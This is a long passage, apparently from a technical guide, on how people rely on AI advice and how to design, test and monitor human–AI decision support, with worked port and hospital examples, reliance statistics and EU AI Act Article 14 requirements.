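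Anchoring can also occur when people give their own estimate first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, the average weight of advice was 0.51, so participants moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. Moving halfway is sensible if the person and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. It is more worrying that participants moved further under time pressure, because time pressure doesn't make the advice better.

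With language models, whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less than how the system combines the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The model analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards, though part of that gain may have come from looking at the cases a second time. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

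Seeing the AI first gave results 8.9 percentage points better for the final diagnosis and next steps than answering first. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though this difference could also be due to chance. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, so neither order clearly improved on it.

An earlier trial used the same cases but gave doctors ordinary access to a language model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises it, doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The structured comparison in the later trial may explain why its doctors gained more, although the two trials used different doctors and set-ups.

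Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the model was anchoring on the doctors' answers. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but it received the doctor's answers in the same message as the case. A hospital could avoid this by having the software produce and save its analysis before receiving the doctor's answer.

A third possibility is to show the evidence before the advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to approve or abort simulated Mars landings with advice from a computer. The computer was always right for 90 participants and right 60% of the time for another 90. Some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, which improved their decisions and their ability to recognise when the computer would fail. However,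 the computer also gave these participants an assessment of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct, so they had extra help as well as seeing the evidence first. A port could try this approach by showing planners the weather and any gaps in a ship's signal before the predicted arrival time.

### Showing confidence

A confidence score gives operators a reason to accept some advice more readily than other advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In one, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative. People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. The combination also did better than either alone on book reviews and on questions from a law school admission test.

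Every group with AI help saw the confidence score, so the experiment does not show how much the score contributed beyond the answer itself. Of the 409 participants whose comments on how they had used the AI were analysed, only 22% mentioned its confidence, and 6% described a threshold above which they were more likely to accept its answer.

Operators can read a score quickly, but developers first have to make it accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that their language model's raw scores were poorly calibrated and corrected them using data with known answers. Suppose a port's model assigned 95% confidence to its choice of berth slot for each of 200 past ships, but only 160 of the choices were right. For similar ships in future, the screen should show 80%. The veterinary study suggests that designers should also be careful with symbols that appear at a threshold, because they make a small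 difference in confidence look large.

The wording of a language model's answers also conveys confidence. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites research in which the assertiveness of a model's answers changed people's trust, but disclaimers about its limitations did not. A standard warning under a confidently worded answer may therefore have little effect on how much people trust it.

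Advice can also hide the operator's uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement. Their confidence rose by 46 points, while the share of correct answers fell by 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced the increase in confidence but had no clear effect on accuracy or on how often people withheld judgement. If a clinician can refer a doubtful case to a colleague, the screen should make that option as visible as accepting or rejecting the advice.

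### What an explanation does

Designers hope that an explanation will seem convincing when the advice is right and odd when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's judgement of a review and, for the law school questions, by supplying short arguments based on a preparation book. No type of explanation produced significantly better decisions than the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw highlights supporting the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw only the score.

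On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. Such an explanation gives reasons for only one side. If it highlights praise at the start of a review, a reader may stop before the complaint at the end, and some participants said they used the highlights to read faster.

An explanation can also make the AI seem more capable than it is. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) had 397 people design an ideal partner for a joint task. Explanations raised people's opinion of the AI's abilities, as did information about which traits mattered for the task. Those who thought the AI more intellectually capable relied on it more, which could happen even when its advice was wrong.

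Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for both that answer and the alternative when its confidence was lower. People then agreed less often with the low-confidence advice, but they still had to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Professional experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about teaching, with or without AI suggestions. When a wrong suggestion appeared without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 76%. With or without explanations, people who saw wrong suggestions did worse than those who saw none.

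According to Degachi and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves reliance only if it makes the answer easy to check. Suppose the port's screen shows that a ship is predicted to arrive at 14:00. The explanation "speed was the most important factor" doesn't help the planner check that time. If the screen instead shows that the ship was 96 nautical miles away at 06:00, travelling at 12 knots, the planner can divide 96 by 12 and get eight hours. They can also compare the position with another source to see whether it is out of date.

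For a language model, links to sources can serve the same purpose. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which people who clicked on the links made more accurate decisions and relied on the model more appropriately. Careful people may click more often, so the links may not fully explain the difference. Few users click on them. In their own experiment with 57 people searching for health information, Degachi and colleagues varied the warmth and formality of the AI's language, which affected how often participants used the source pages. Quoting the relevant passage next to each claim would save users a click, though they would still need to read it.

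### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that encourages people to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to click to see its advice, some had to choose before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others immediately saw the advice and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

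| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall performance hardly changed. If the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when its advice was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with cognitive forcing. The extra step seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad advice.

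The three steps did not differ significantly, so a port might start with the quickest. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 ships. A button that reveals the advice takes a second, but some operators may never press it. Users' preferences are a poor basis for this choice, because participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

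People may also accept advice because they have little to gain from checking it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to misaligned incentives, and reports an experiment with 180 people in which changing those incentives reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance. Bansal and colleagues had used a similar idea on the reviews, paying a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants could not reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. A port that judges planners only by how many ships they process gives them little reason to check advice, however it is presented.

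### Choosing the form of support by reinforcement learning

The best form of support may depend on the person and the case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that chooses the form of support accordingly. Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises reward. The offline version learns from decisions people have already made, so it does not experiment on users while they work.

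Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do Pilates rather than skip rope. Each question tested one of four concepts: the person's goal, a suitable intensity, a medical condition or safety.

The system describes each situation, or state, by five facts:

- the concept in the question
- whether the AI's answer is right
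- whether the participant has answered at least 60% of earlier questions on that concept correctly
- whether the participant did well on three opening questions without help
- whether the participant scored high or low on "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort

With four concepts and two values for each of the other four variables, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the system can take one of four actions: give no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both behind a button.

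The reward is

*r* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* + *λ* × *d*,

where *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and *d* records whether they answer a later question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight *λ* sets the balance between accuracy now and learning for later.

To collect data, Buçinca and colleagues gave 142 people 33 questions each and varied the form of support largely at random on 24 of them. The other nine questions, which came with no help, measured what participants knew before, during and after. The researchers then used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-term reward for each action in each state. After every recorded decision, it updates the estimate:

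new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × the highest *Q* in the next state − *Q*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *α* the size of each adjustment and *γ* the weight given to future rewards. Suppose the estimate for showing a recommendation in some state is 0.50, *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0. The estimate rises to 0.55 if a participant then answers correctly and falls to 0.45 otherwise. After 200 passes through the data, the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state.

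For the accuracy policy, the researchers set *λ* and *γ* to 0, so that only the current answer counted. For the learning policy, they set *λ* to 1 and *γ* to 0.99. The data were sparse for this purpose, because the 3,408 decisions with varied support cover 256 combinations of state and action, an average of about 13 each.

The accuracy policy mostly showed help when the AI was right and hid it when the AI was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes used the button instead of hiding the advice. They had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so for them a button was almost the same as no help. The learning policy showed them explanations without recommendations more often, which left them to work out the answer.

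Two experiments with new participants tested the policies. The usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation, served as the main comparison.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy policy against the usual design | More correct answers in both personality groups | More correct answers in both personality groups |
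| Group that did significantly better than the AI | High need for cognition (75%) | Low need for cognition (77%) |
| Learning policy against the usual design | No significant difference in learning | No significant difference in learning |
| Learning policy against the accuracy policy | More learning, but only with low need for cognition | No significant difference in learning |

In the second experiment, the accuracy policy also did better than both choosing the form of support at random and always showing only an explanation. A policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight did not differ significantly from the specialised policies on either goal.

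Learning was harder to improve. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment had too little practice, with 15 supported questions instead of 21. The explanations also taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

In the second experiment, participants low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from the usual design, but they also relied more on wrong advice. This complicates the idea that people over-rely on AI because they don't think. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact, such as that running provides intense exercise. People could think about that fact, learn it and still choose the wrong exercises.

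The main weakness of the accuracy result is that the system had information on whether the AI was right. With only two options, that information is enough to identify the right answer without a person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. A port would have to use a misclassification detector instead. The example detector in the previous section flagged 90 of 150 errors and 110 correct predictions. Hiding the advice for every flagged ship would therefore withhold 110 correct predictions from planners and still show them 60 wrong ones. The experiments suggest what adaptive support could achieve with a nearly perfect detector, on a simple task with online volunteers and paid workers.

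### Training people instead of changing the screen

A team can also teach operators when the AI tends to fail, without changing what the screen shows. Researchers have tried this less often than explanations, but Buçinca and colleagues list several studies of training before the task, including work by Mozannar and others that uses examples to teach people when to defer to a classifier.

Feedback is probably the most important part. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, people became much less willing to follow a model that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answers. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and it may have worked in the book review task. Most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there, and participants who saw explanations did better on its wrong answers than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest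 that people may have learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

A port could train each planner on 40 past ships. For each one, the planner would choose a berth slot, see the model's advice, decide again and then learn when the ship arrived. At two minutes per ship, this takes 80 minutes, whereas adding a 30-second wait to 1,000 real decisions takes 500. If half the training examples are model errors, the port should tell planners that the model is right 85% of the time in normal use. Otherwise they may learn to distrust it in general instead of learning which ships it tends to get wrong.

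Training works best when errors follow a pattern that planners can see, such as missing signals in storms. It must be repeated when a new version of the model fails in different ways. It helps little if planners have no time to use what they learned. The port should test planners on ships they have not seen before to check the effect of the training.

### Better judgement or more compliance?

One objection to adaptive support is that a system that learns how to influence people may simply learn how to make them comply. The accuracy policy gives this objection some support, because it raised accuracy mainly by controlling when people saw advice, and there is little sign that it made them better at judging the advice. If such a system is confident and wrong, it will present bad advice in the form people are most likely to accept.

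Rewarding a system when people accept its advice would train it to persuade them, and rewarding user satisfaction might train it to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that when people moved from reading advice to choosing an AI adviser for new tasks, they shifted towards advisers that recommended decisions in line with their own values. Rewarding correct decisions is safer, but a system could still increase its reward just by making people follow the AI more often.

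Suppose the cautious planner from the earlier reliance test starts using an adaptive screen. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) rises from 0.70 to 0.90, and relative self-reliance (RSR) falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Among the 250 ships on which the planner and the AI disagree, correct decisions rise from 165 to 175, but the planner now abandons 60 of their own correct answers instead of 40. If the AI later gets worse, the planner will be less able to correct its mistakes.

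Hidden advice can also distort these measures. If the system hides a wrong prediction, a planner who was already right keeps the right answer without having to reject wrong advice. Counting these ships would raise RSR even if the planner's judgement had not changed. The port should therefore calculate RAIR and RSR only from cases in which the planner saw the advice, and report the hidden cases separately.

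| Measure | Sign that people are complying instead of judging |
|---|---|
| RAIR and RSR for visible advice | RAIR rises and RSR falls |
| Decisions in a session with all advice visible | Planners accept more wrong advice than before the port introduced the adaptive screen |
| Decisions without the AI | Accuracy falls over several months |
| Time spent on right and wrong advice | Both become equally short |
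| Acceptance after the system has sometimes withheld advice | Planners accept whatever appears, including errors |

For the last measure, the port could use the design from *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Participants made six decisions in which the AI either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it, and the researchers then measured how readily they accepted advice on two further decisions. Planners could reasonably infer that any advice they see has passed a check, which would leave them less prepared for errors the detector misses.

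The port could also choose the form of support at random for a small share of low-risk ships. Comparing these with the rest would show whether the policy still helps and would provide new data for retraining it.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the system's goals themselves and decide which personal information it may use. A score for how much someone enjoys thinking could help the software choose a form of support, but a manager could also use it to decide whom to promote. In their data, this trait clearly affected which support the policy chose when the aim was to improve learning, but not when the aim was to improve accuracy. A port that wants only more accurate berth plans therefore has little reason to collect this score.

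## Testing the operator and the AI together before release

A port that has chosen a model, a deferral rule and a screen still does not know how its planners will make decisions using all three. It can find out by giving planners realistic cases and comparing the decisions they make with the AI's help to those that they and the AI would each make alone. Lee argues that such a test should show whether users can recognise the AI's failures and recover from them. People can score well in a short test just by copying the AI, but copying stops working when the model or the cases change.

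### A test protocol

A port could proceed as follows, and a hospital or newsroom could adapt most of the steps.

1. Write down the success criteria and the planned analysis before anyone sees a result.
2. Draw past arrivals at random from a period after the model's training data ends. Check that storms and small shipping lines appear about as often as in normal work.
3. Establish the right answers. The port has arrival records. A hospital may need biopsy results, or a panel of specialists who judge each case separately without seeing the AI's advice.
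4. Recruit the planners who will use the system, including new staff and the night shift, and give them the training they would get at release.
5. Run the AI alone on every case. Have planners decide some cases without it and others with the real screen, with chance deciding which cases go where. No planner should see the same ship twice.
6. Use a sequential test on a further set of ships, because the real screen may not record the first answers needed for relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).
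7. Reproduce the pace of a shift, including phone calls and interruptions. Lee notes that standard tests rarely reflect time pressure or the fact that people have to answer for their decisions.

The choice of cases limits how widely a test's results apply. In the knee study described earlier, Cabitza and colleagues used scans that a radiologist had picked to represent challenging cases, so the results are weak evidence of how radiologists would use the AI on routine scans.

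The port might set these criteria:

- Planners with the AI make more right decisions than either planners or the AI alone, by more than chance would explain.
- RSR is at least 0.60, and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.50.
- The share of ships in the right berth slot differs by no more than ten percentage points between large and small lines.
- Planners keep up with the normal rate of arrivals.

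Without such a list, a team can easily mistake a chance result for an improvement. If a new screen has no effect and the team tests ten independent measures at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Replay, simulation, silent running and trials

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective replay | The model makes predictions for past cases | The model's accuracy and calibration | How people respond to the advice |
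| Simulation | Operators decide past or invented cases away from live work | Reliance, decision quality and time per case | Effects on real outcomes, or habits that form over months |
| Silent running | The model runs on live data, but operators do not see its output | Faults in the data feed, current accuracy, and how often operators and the AI disagree | How people respond to the advice |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the AI in live use | The effect on decisions and outcomes in that workplace | Whether the effect would be the same elsewhere, or with a new version |

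Replaying past cases takes little effort, but the model must receive only the information it would have had at the time. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) describes a model that estimates how long an ambulance will take and how uncertain that estimate is. It uses only details available at dispatch and routes calculated in advance. The researchers tested it on records from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, in southern Sweden, and treat the results as evidence of accuracy and calibration. As a next step, they propose testing the model in other places and studying its effect on dispatchers' decisions and on patients.

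Past decisions can also distort a replay. If the port told a ship to slow down because its berth was full, the recorded arrival time partly reflects that instruction. A model that predicted an earlier arrival may have been right about when the ship would have arrived without the instruction.

Simulation lets operators take part in testing without putting anyone at risk. DRIVER+, a European project on crisis management, required its test-bed to let practitioners try new tools in a realistic, controlled setting without interfering with real operations. The project also separated the participants from the staff who prepare, run and evaluate the trial. At the port, someone other than the planners' manager could play the ships' agents on the phone.

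Cabitza and colleagues simulated the AI as well. This lets researchers control the number of errors, but it also matters which cases the AI gets wrong. A real model may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard. If a simulated one fails at random, many of its errors will fall on easy cases, where an expert notices them at once, and RSR will look better than it would in use.

Unlike a simulation, silent running records what operators decide in live work without advice. After three months, the port would know how often its planners were right and the model wrong, and could use that figure to plan a larger test. Before a hospital switches the model on, it should decide whether to tell clinicians if the hidden model flags a cancer they have missed.

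A randomised trial gives the best evidence of an effect on real outcomes, but the port has to choose whether to randomise ships or weeks. If it showed planners the prediction for every second ship, moving one ship would change which berths were free for the next, so the two groups would affect each other. Randomising whole weeks avoids most of this but leaves far fewer units to compare. For low-risk berths, the port could add a third group of weeks in which the software decides alone.

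Before a large trial, a hospital would usually test the AI with a small group of clinicians on live cases. Kondylakis, in *Pharos Webinar*, cites DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting such early clinical studies of decision support. He also notes that there is little high-quality evidence that AI tools improve clinical performance or patients' outcomes.

### How many cases a test needs

Most cases in a test contribute nothing to RSR, which counts only those where the operator was right at first and the AI wrong. If these make up 10% of cases, as in the port example, 1,000 ships give 100 observations. For an RSR of 0.60, the 95% margin of error is

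1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10,

so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70.

Comparing two screens takes more. Suppose the port wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from *p*₁ = 0.60 to *p*₂ = 0.70, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With *p̄* as the average of the two, the number of observations for each screen is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

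This gives about 356 observations per group, or some 3,560 ships. At five minutes per ship, each group would need almost 300 hours of planners' time. Detecting a larger effect, such as a rise from 0.60 to 0.80, would need only 82 observations per group, or about 820 ships.

Showing that the pair beats the AI alone can be just as demanding. The cautious planner in the earlier example made 60 correct overrides and 45 wrong ones across 1,000 ships, a net gain of 15 correct decisions over the AI. The margin of error on that gain is about 20 decisions either way, so a test of that size would not establish complementarity. A test would need about 3,700 ships to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain.

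All these numbers assume that the observations are independent, which they seldom are. A planner who gives in to the AI once is more likely to do so again, so 30 decisions by one person carry less information than one decision each by 30 people. A common correction multiplies the required number by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of relevant observations per planner and *ρ* the correlation between them. If each planner supplies 30 and *ρ* is 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. The 356 observations become about 870 per group, from about 29 planners and 8,700 ships.

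Adding more ships cannot make up for having too few planners. With 12 planners per group and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of ships would provide only as much information as 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240 independent observations, fewer than the 356 needed. A small port would do better to have every planner use both screens, in random order and with different ships. Each planner's results on one screen can then be compared with their own results on the other, so steady differences between planners matter much less.

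Cabitza and colleagues also adjust for repeated decisions, using a formula that, at their assumed correlation of 0.75, quadruples the variance and so doubles the width of an interval. For one endoscopy study, however, they report an appropriate reliance of 0.30 with an interval from 0.29 to 0.31. Even if all 274 clinicians had judged all 30 videos, the interval would be that narrow only if the 8,220 decisions were independent. The published interval therefore seems to omit the correction, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

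### Extra errors, students and observers

A port can test with fewer ships if it adds cases that the AI is known to have got wrong. Suppose it adds 300 such cases to the 1,000 ships in the earlier example, and planners judge two thirds of them correctly, as they did with the original errors. The test then has 300 observations for RSR instead of 100, and comparing two screens takes about 1,540 ships per group instead of 3,560.

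The enlarged test makes raw accuracy misleading, though. Of 1,300 decisions, the cautious planner would get 1,000 right alone and only 985 right with the AI, so the AI would seem to do harm. At the real error rate, the AI raises the same planner's accuracy from 80% to 86.5%. The port should therefore calculate RAIR and RSR from the enlarged test, then apply them to the mix of cases in its normal work.

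Reweighting doesn't correct for a change in behaviour. Planners who meet an error on every third ship may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which raises RSR and lowers RAIR. Withholding the right answers until the end makes the extra errors harder to notice. The port can also give some planners the normal error rate and check whether they behave differently. The added errors should be the model's own, taken from a replay, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot.

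Students are cheaper to recruit than planners, but they usually know less about the task, so they have more to gain from good advice and less basis for rejecting bad advice. A test with students would probably exaggerate both the benefit of the AI and over-reliance on it. It can still reveal a confusing button or an easily misread chart before the port takes planners off their shifts. Planners who volunteer can also skew the results if mostly those who already like the AI sign up.

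People who know someone is watching may check more carefully than usual. They may also follow the AI more if they think management wants the project to succeed. Testing them in secret would be wrong, and in many workplaces illegal, but the port can reduce the effect by promising that managers will not see individual results and by running the test for weeks instead of an afternoon. It can estimate how much of the effect remains by comparing logs from the test with logs from ordinary shifts. If planners spend 150 seconds per ship in the test and 90 on an ordinary shift, the test results probably overstate how well they catch errors.

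### The THEMIS 5.0 pilots

Fundación Valenciaport lists a THEMIS 5.0 pilot in the port of Valencia among its tasks. According to CORDIS, the project's pilot plan covers the scenarios, common operational planning and progress monitoring. It also sets out how the project would evaluate user experience and adoption at two stages of testing. The partners intended to revise their conceptual models based on feedback from the pilots.

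The CORDIS summary for the period to March 2025 still describes real-world piloting as "upcoming". By then the project had built working prototypes of its main AI modules. Neither CORDIS nor the partners' project pages give any outcome data from the pilots. The partners may have unpublished results, but for now there is no public evidence that the THEMIS tools improved anyone's decisions.

The plan as outlined also gives reason for caution about any results, because good scores for user experience and adoption would not show that decisions had improved. To show that, a pilot would need a sequential test on cases with known answers, and results for the AI alone.

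### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly. Its Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

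Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. A test can produce evidence on each.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence from a test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Operators predict its errors on past cases and notice a simulated fault |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Operators can describe the tendency, and RSR shows whether they resist wrong advice |
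| Interpret the output correctly | Operators explain what a confidence of 80% means |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Operators override wrong advice within the time available |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Operators halt it during a drill and carry on without it |

For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

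In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the dates from which the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, apply.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
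| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment as examples from Annex III, whose original date was 2 August 2026. It gives medical devices as an example of regulated products, so a hospital's diagnostic model would generally fall under the 2028 date. The port's arrival model may not be high-risk, because under the amendment, software intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function. Optimising an older system could end its exemption, because a significant design change after the relevant date would bring it under the new rules.

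In the meantime, providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, have a weaker duty under the amended Article 4 to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### What a test can show about compliance

A good result can show that the operators tested understood the system, could override it and usually did so when it was wrong. A bad result can be even more informative, because if trained clinicians cannot find the override button, or if they follow almost all of the system's wrong advice, the provider will struggle to argue that people can oversee it effectively.

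Passing is harder to interpret because Article 14 sets no minimum RSR and no maximum rate of over-reliance. It requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. A hospital whose clinicians all pass a quiz on automation bias but have an RSR of 0.20 might meet the wording on awareness while failing the broader aim of preventing harm. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines why the awareness duty is difficult to enforce and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider's test cannot determine how many cases per hour a hospital will later expect its clinicians to read.

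Technical standards could eventually supply more definite criteria, but the amendment cites delays in preparing them as a reason for moving the dates. It also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. Until these exist, a team has to choose and defend its own thresholds. Even an excellent result on oversight would not show that the whole system complies, because the requirements for high-risk systems also include risk management, data quality and record-keeping.

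## Monitoring systems in use, with four cases

A test before release covers one version of the system and a fixed set of cases. After release, suppliers update the model, a port opens new routes, databases develop faults and planners get used to the advice. To notice when decisions get worse, the team has to record what the AI advised, what the operator did and what happened afterwards.

### What to record

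The table shows a possible record for one ship.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and inputs | Version 3.2; position received at 05:40 | Recalculating the advice later to find data faults |
| Advice and confidence | 12:00–18:00 slot, 80% | Checking accuracy and calibration |
| When the advice appeared and whether the operator opened it | Shown at 06:00, opened at 06:10 | Telling rejected advice from advice nobody saw |
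| First decision, for a sample of ships | 18:00–24:00 slot | Measuring reliance |
| Final decision and time taken | 18:00–24:00 slot, 70 seconds | Counting overrides and noticing hasty decisions |
| Reason for an override | Pilot reports engine trouble | Deciding what to fix |
| Outcome | Ship arrived at 19:10 | Finding out who was right |

The port could ask planners for a first decision on a random 5% of ships, since asking on every ship would slow them down. At 250 ships a week, this gives about 650 first decisions a year. If the planner is right and the AI is wrong for 10% of these ships, as in the earlier example, relative self-reliance (RSR) would be calculated from 65 ships and have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The port would notice a sharp drop in RSR but could miss a slow decline.

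Operators can choose the reason for an override from a short list: "The data are wrong", "I know something the AI doesn't", "I disagree" or "I can't act on this". Each reason needs a different response, and only "I disagree" is a direct complaint about the model's judgement.

### What should trigger a review

A rate that moves a little from week to week may reflect only chance. The cautious planner in the earlier example overrode the AI for 105 ships in 1,000. With 250 ships a week, the normal range for this rate is roughly

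0.105 ± 3 × √(0.105 × 0.895 ÷ 250) = 0.105 ± 0.058,

or between 4.7% and 16.3%. Limits of three standard errors would produce a false alarm about once in seven years, while limits of two would produce one every five months or so, for each measure the port tracks. Storms affect many ships at once, so the real range will be somewhat wider.

| Signal | When to review | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
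| Recalculated advice | It differs from what operators saw in more than 1% of cases | Databases and sensors |
| Accuracy, once outcomes arrive | It falls below the agreed minimum, overall or for one group | New routes, changed equipment, a recent update |
| Override rate | It leaves its normal range in either direction | Whether the model or the operators changed |
| Decision time | It drops sharply although cases are no easier | Staffing, and whether operators still catch errors |
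| Serious harm or a near miss | Every case | What the operator saw, and when |

A low override rate deserves as much attention as a high one. If overrides fall by half after a model update, planners may be responding sensibly to a large gain in accuracy, but they may have stopped checking the model's output if its accuracy has not changed.

### Why overrides make poor training labels

Operators' feedback can lead a team to change the wording of an alert, the threshold for showing it, the data or the model. Changes to the wording or threshold are the safest, because the team can read the complaints, make a change and watch the result. Retraining the model on operators' decisions is riskier, because it treats those decisions as correct.

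Evidence against treating every rejected alert as an error comes from AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes in Kenya. In a randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 of its most serious alerts. The panel rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. Only 82 alerts had a lower rating, so at least 150 of the 232 rejected alerts (65%) contained advice that the panel considered sound. Some of these rejections may still have been reasonable, because safe advice can be unnecessary, but a model trained to treat every rejection as an error would stop giving a lot of good advice.

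Acceptance is no more reliable as a label. The panel judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified, whether or not they had followed the advice. This is surprisingly low, since clinicians followed most of the alerts at least in part. The panel may have counted partial compliance as unjustified.

Final decisions also reflect the AI's influence. If the port measures the AI's accuracy against them, it gets the agreement rate from the earlier example, which was 89.5% with the cautious planner and 95.5% with the deferential one, although the AI is right 85% of the time. The AI appears more accurate when people accept its errors more readily, and retraining it on those decisions teaches it to repeat the errors.

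The port can avoid this by using actual arrival times, but a hospital may have no equivalent record for patients the model cleared. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and the hospital orders biopsies only for flagged patients. The other ten patients with cancer are then recorded as healthy. According to these records, the model has found every cancer, and retraining on them will train it to classify similar patients as healthy.

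Checking a random sample of unflagged patients would reveal the problem in principle, but a 5% sample of the 900 would contain an average of only 0.5 cancers. For a rare disease, the hospital has to follow patients until missed cancers become apparent, or ask specialists who have not seen the AI's output to read a much larger sample. It should also keep a set of independently labelled cases out of all retraining, so that it can compare each new version of the AI with the last.

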